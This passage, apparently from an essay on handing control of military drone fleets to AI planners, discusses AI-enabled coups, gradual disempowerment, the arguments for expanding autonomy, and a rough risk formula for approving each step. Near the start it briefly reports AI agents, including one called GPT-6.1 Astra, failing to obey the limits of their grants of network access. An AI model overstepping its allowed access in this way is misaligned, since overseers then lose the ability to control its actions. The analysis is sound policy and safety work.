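These incidents are only indirect evidence about physical machines, because the agents worked through computer networks and had no vehicles. A flight controller whose only outputs move an aircraft's control surfaces can't break into a company's computers. Physical machines also need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and a drone that leaves its test range is easier to notice than a stray program. The incidents are more relevant to the general planners that could direct a fleet, since these would need network access to do their jobs. A grant of control might specify which systems a planner may use, but GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a capable agent may not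 reliably obey that kind of limit, so something outside the planner has to enforce it.

### Obedient forces and AI-enabled coups

Even a perfectly reliable system could be dangerous if it obeyed the wrong people. Anyone who wants to seize a government by force has so far needed soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

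Automation reduces the number of people who can refuse to carry out an order. Swarmer's software let a Ukrainian unit use six fewer people per mission, which is a great help in a war but also removes six people who could have refused. If one office could direct thousands of armed vehicles, a handful of people might be enough to operate them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is good at planning a takeover. The paper recommends that military systems obey the law rather than any one person, and that several people share control of them.

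Testing for obedience doesn't help here, because obedience is what such a group would need. An approver would have to give the system unlawful orders in an exercise and see whether it refuses them. However, a system built to refuse unlawful orders might wrongly refuse a lawful one in battle.

Automation may not make coups easier overall. Human soldiers have carried out plenty of them, and software that records every order could make a conspiracy harder to hide. Drone fleets will also need people to fuel and repair them for some time. The danger probably depends less on how many drones a country has than on how many separate people must agree before the drones can be used at home. NSPM-11's rule against supplier off switches removes one possible check on a government, but it also prevents a few company employees from holding the power to shut the systems off.

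### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any plot. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions would depend less on people, and those in charge would have less reason to listen to everyone else, even though laws and elections would still exist.

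Competition could remove most human checks through steps that each look sensible. Suppose two rival air forces each cut the share of decisions that people check by a fifth every year, in response to the other's cuts. After ten years, that share is about 11 per cent of what it was at the start. Nobody proposed a cut of 89 per cent, and officials could truthfully call each year's change modest. By then, neither side may have enough trained people to restore the earlier level of checking.

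The argument doesn't assume that the system is deceptive or even unreliable. It is harder to test than a claim about one machine because it concerns whole societies over many years. People have stopped similar races before. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how competition led steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies to neglect safety until regulation made them bear the costs. So far, they see no haphazard rush to adopt AI.

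But no higher authority could regulate two rival states in this way, so they would have to agree on limits themselves. The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slow that process can be.

### The case for going ahead

Waiting also leads to deaths. If regulators had required statistical proof about deaths before letting Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, most of the 47 serious crashes that the company says its cars avoided would presumably have happened. Armed forces have a similar reason to send an uncrewed boat into a minefield or an uncrewed truck down a road the enemy is shelling.

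Some jobs are also too fast for people, such as avoiding an oncoming ship that appears late on radar or defending against forty missiles at once.

Supporters of expansion also hope to prevent wars. A country that can replace lost drones quickly and keep fighting without risking many pilots is a less tempting target. But these abilities could also make its leaders more willing to start a war, and rival systems might escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them. Deterrence is therefore a better argument for drones that defend territory than for autonomous weapons in general.

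The most persuasive argument for governments is probably that their rivals won't wait. Cotra expects that if very powerful AI is possible, someone will race to build it and everyone else will feel pressure to build it first. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. This worry is reasonable, but it needs evidence about what the rivals can do, and the largest Chinese claims about drone swarms came without independent figures.

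An approver can put both sides into one rough calculation. Let q be the chance that the system is conditional, B the benefit of expanding its control if it is reliable, and L the loss if it isn't. Expansion is worthwhile on average if

(1 − q) × B > q × L

which means that L must be less than (1 − q)/q times B. With q at 10 per cent, the loss can be up to 9 times the benefit. Ten passes that cut q to 3.7 per cent raise the limit to about 26 times.

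That might easily justify letting a supply truck use a second road, where the worst likely outcome is one bad accident. If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, as it might be for a large armed fleet that nobody could take back, q has to be below about 0.1 per cent to justify the step. A record that justifies one step can therefore be far too weak to justify the next.

Pressure from a rival raises the benefit B, because it makes waiting more harmful. Doubling B doubles the loss that an approver can accept, which could decide a close case but makes little difference when the loss L is 1,000 times the benefit. A rival's progress does not lower q. It is often easier to lower L by limiting how many vehicles the system directs, what weapons they carry and how long the permission lasts.
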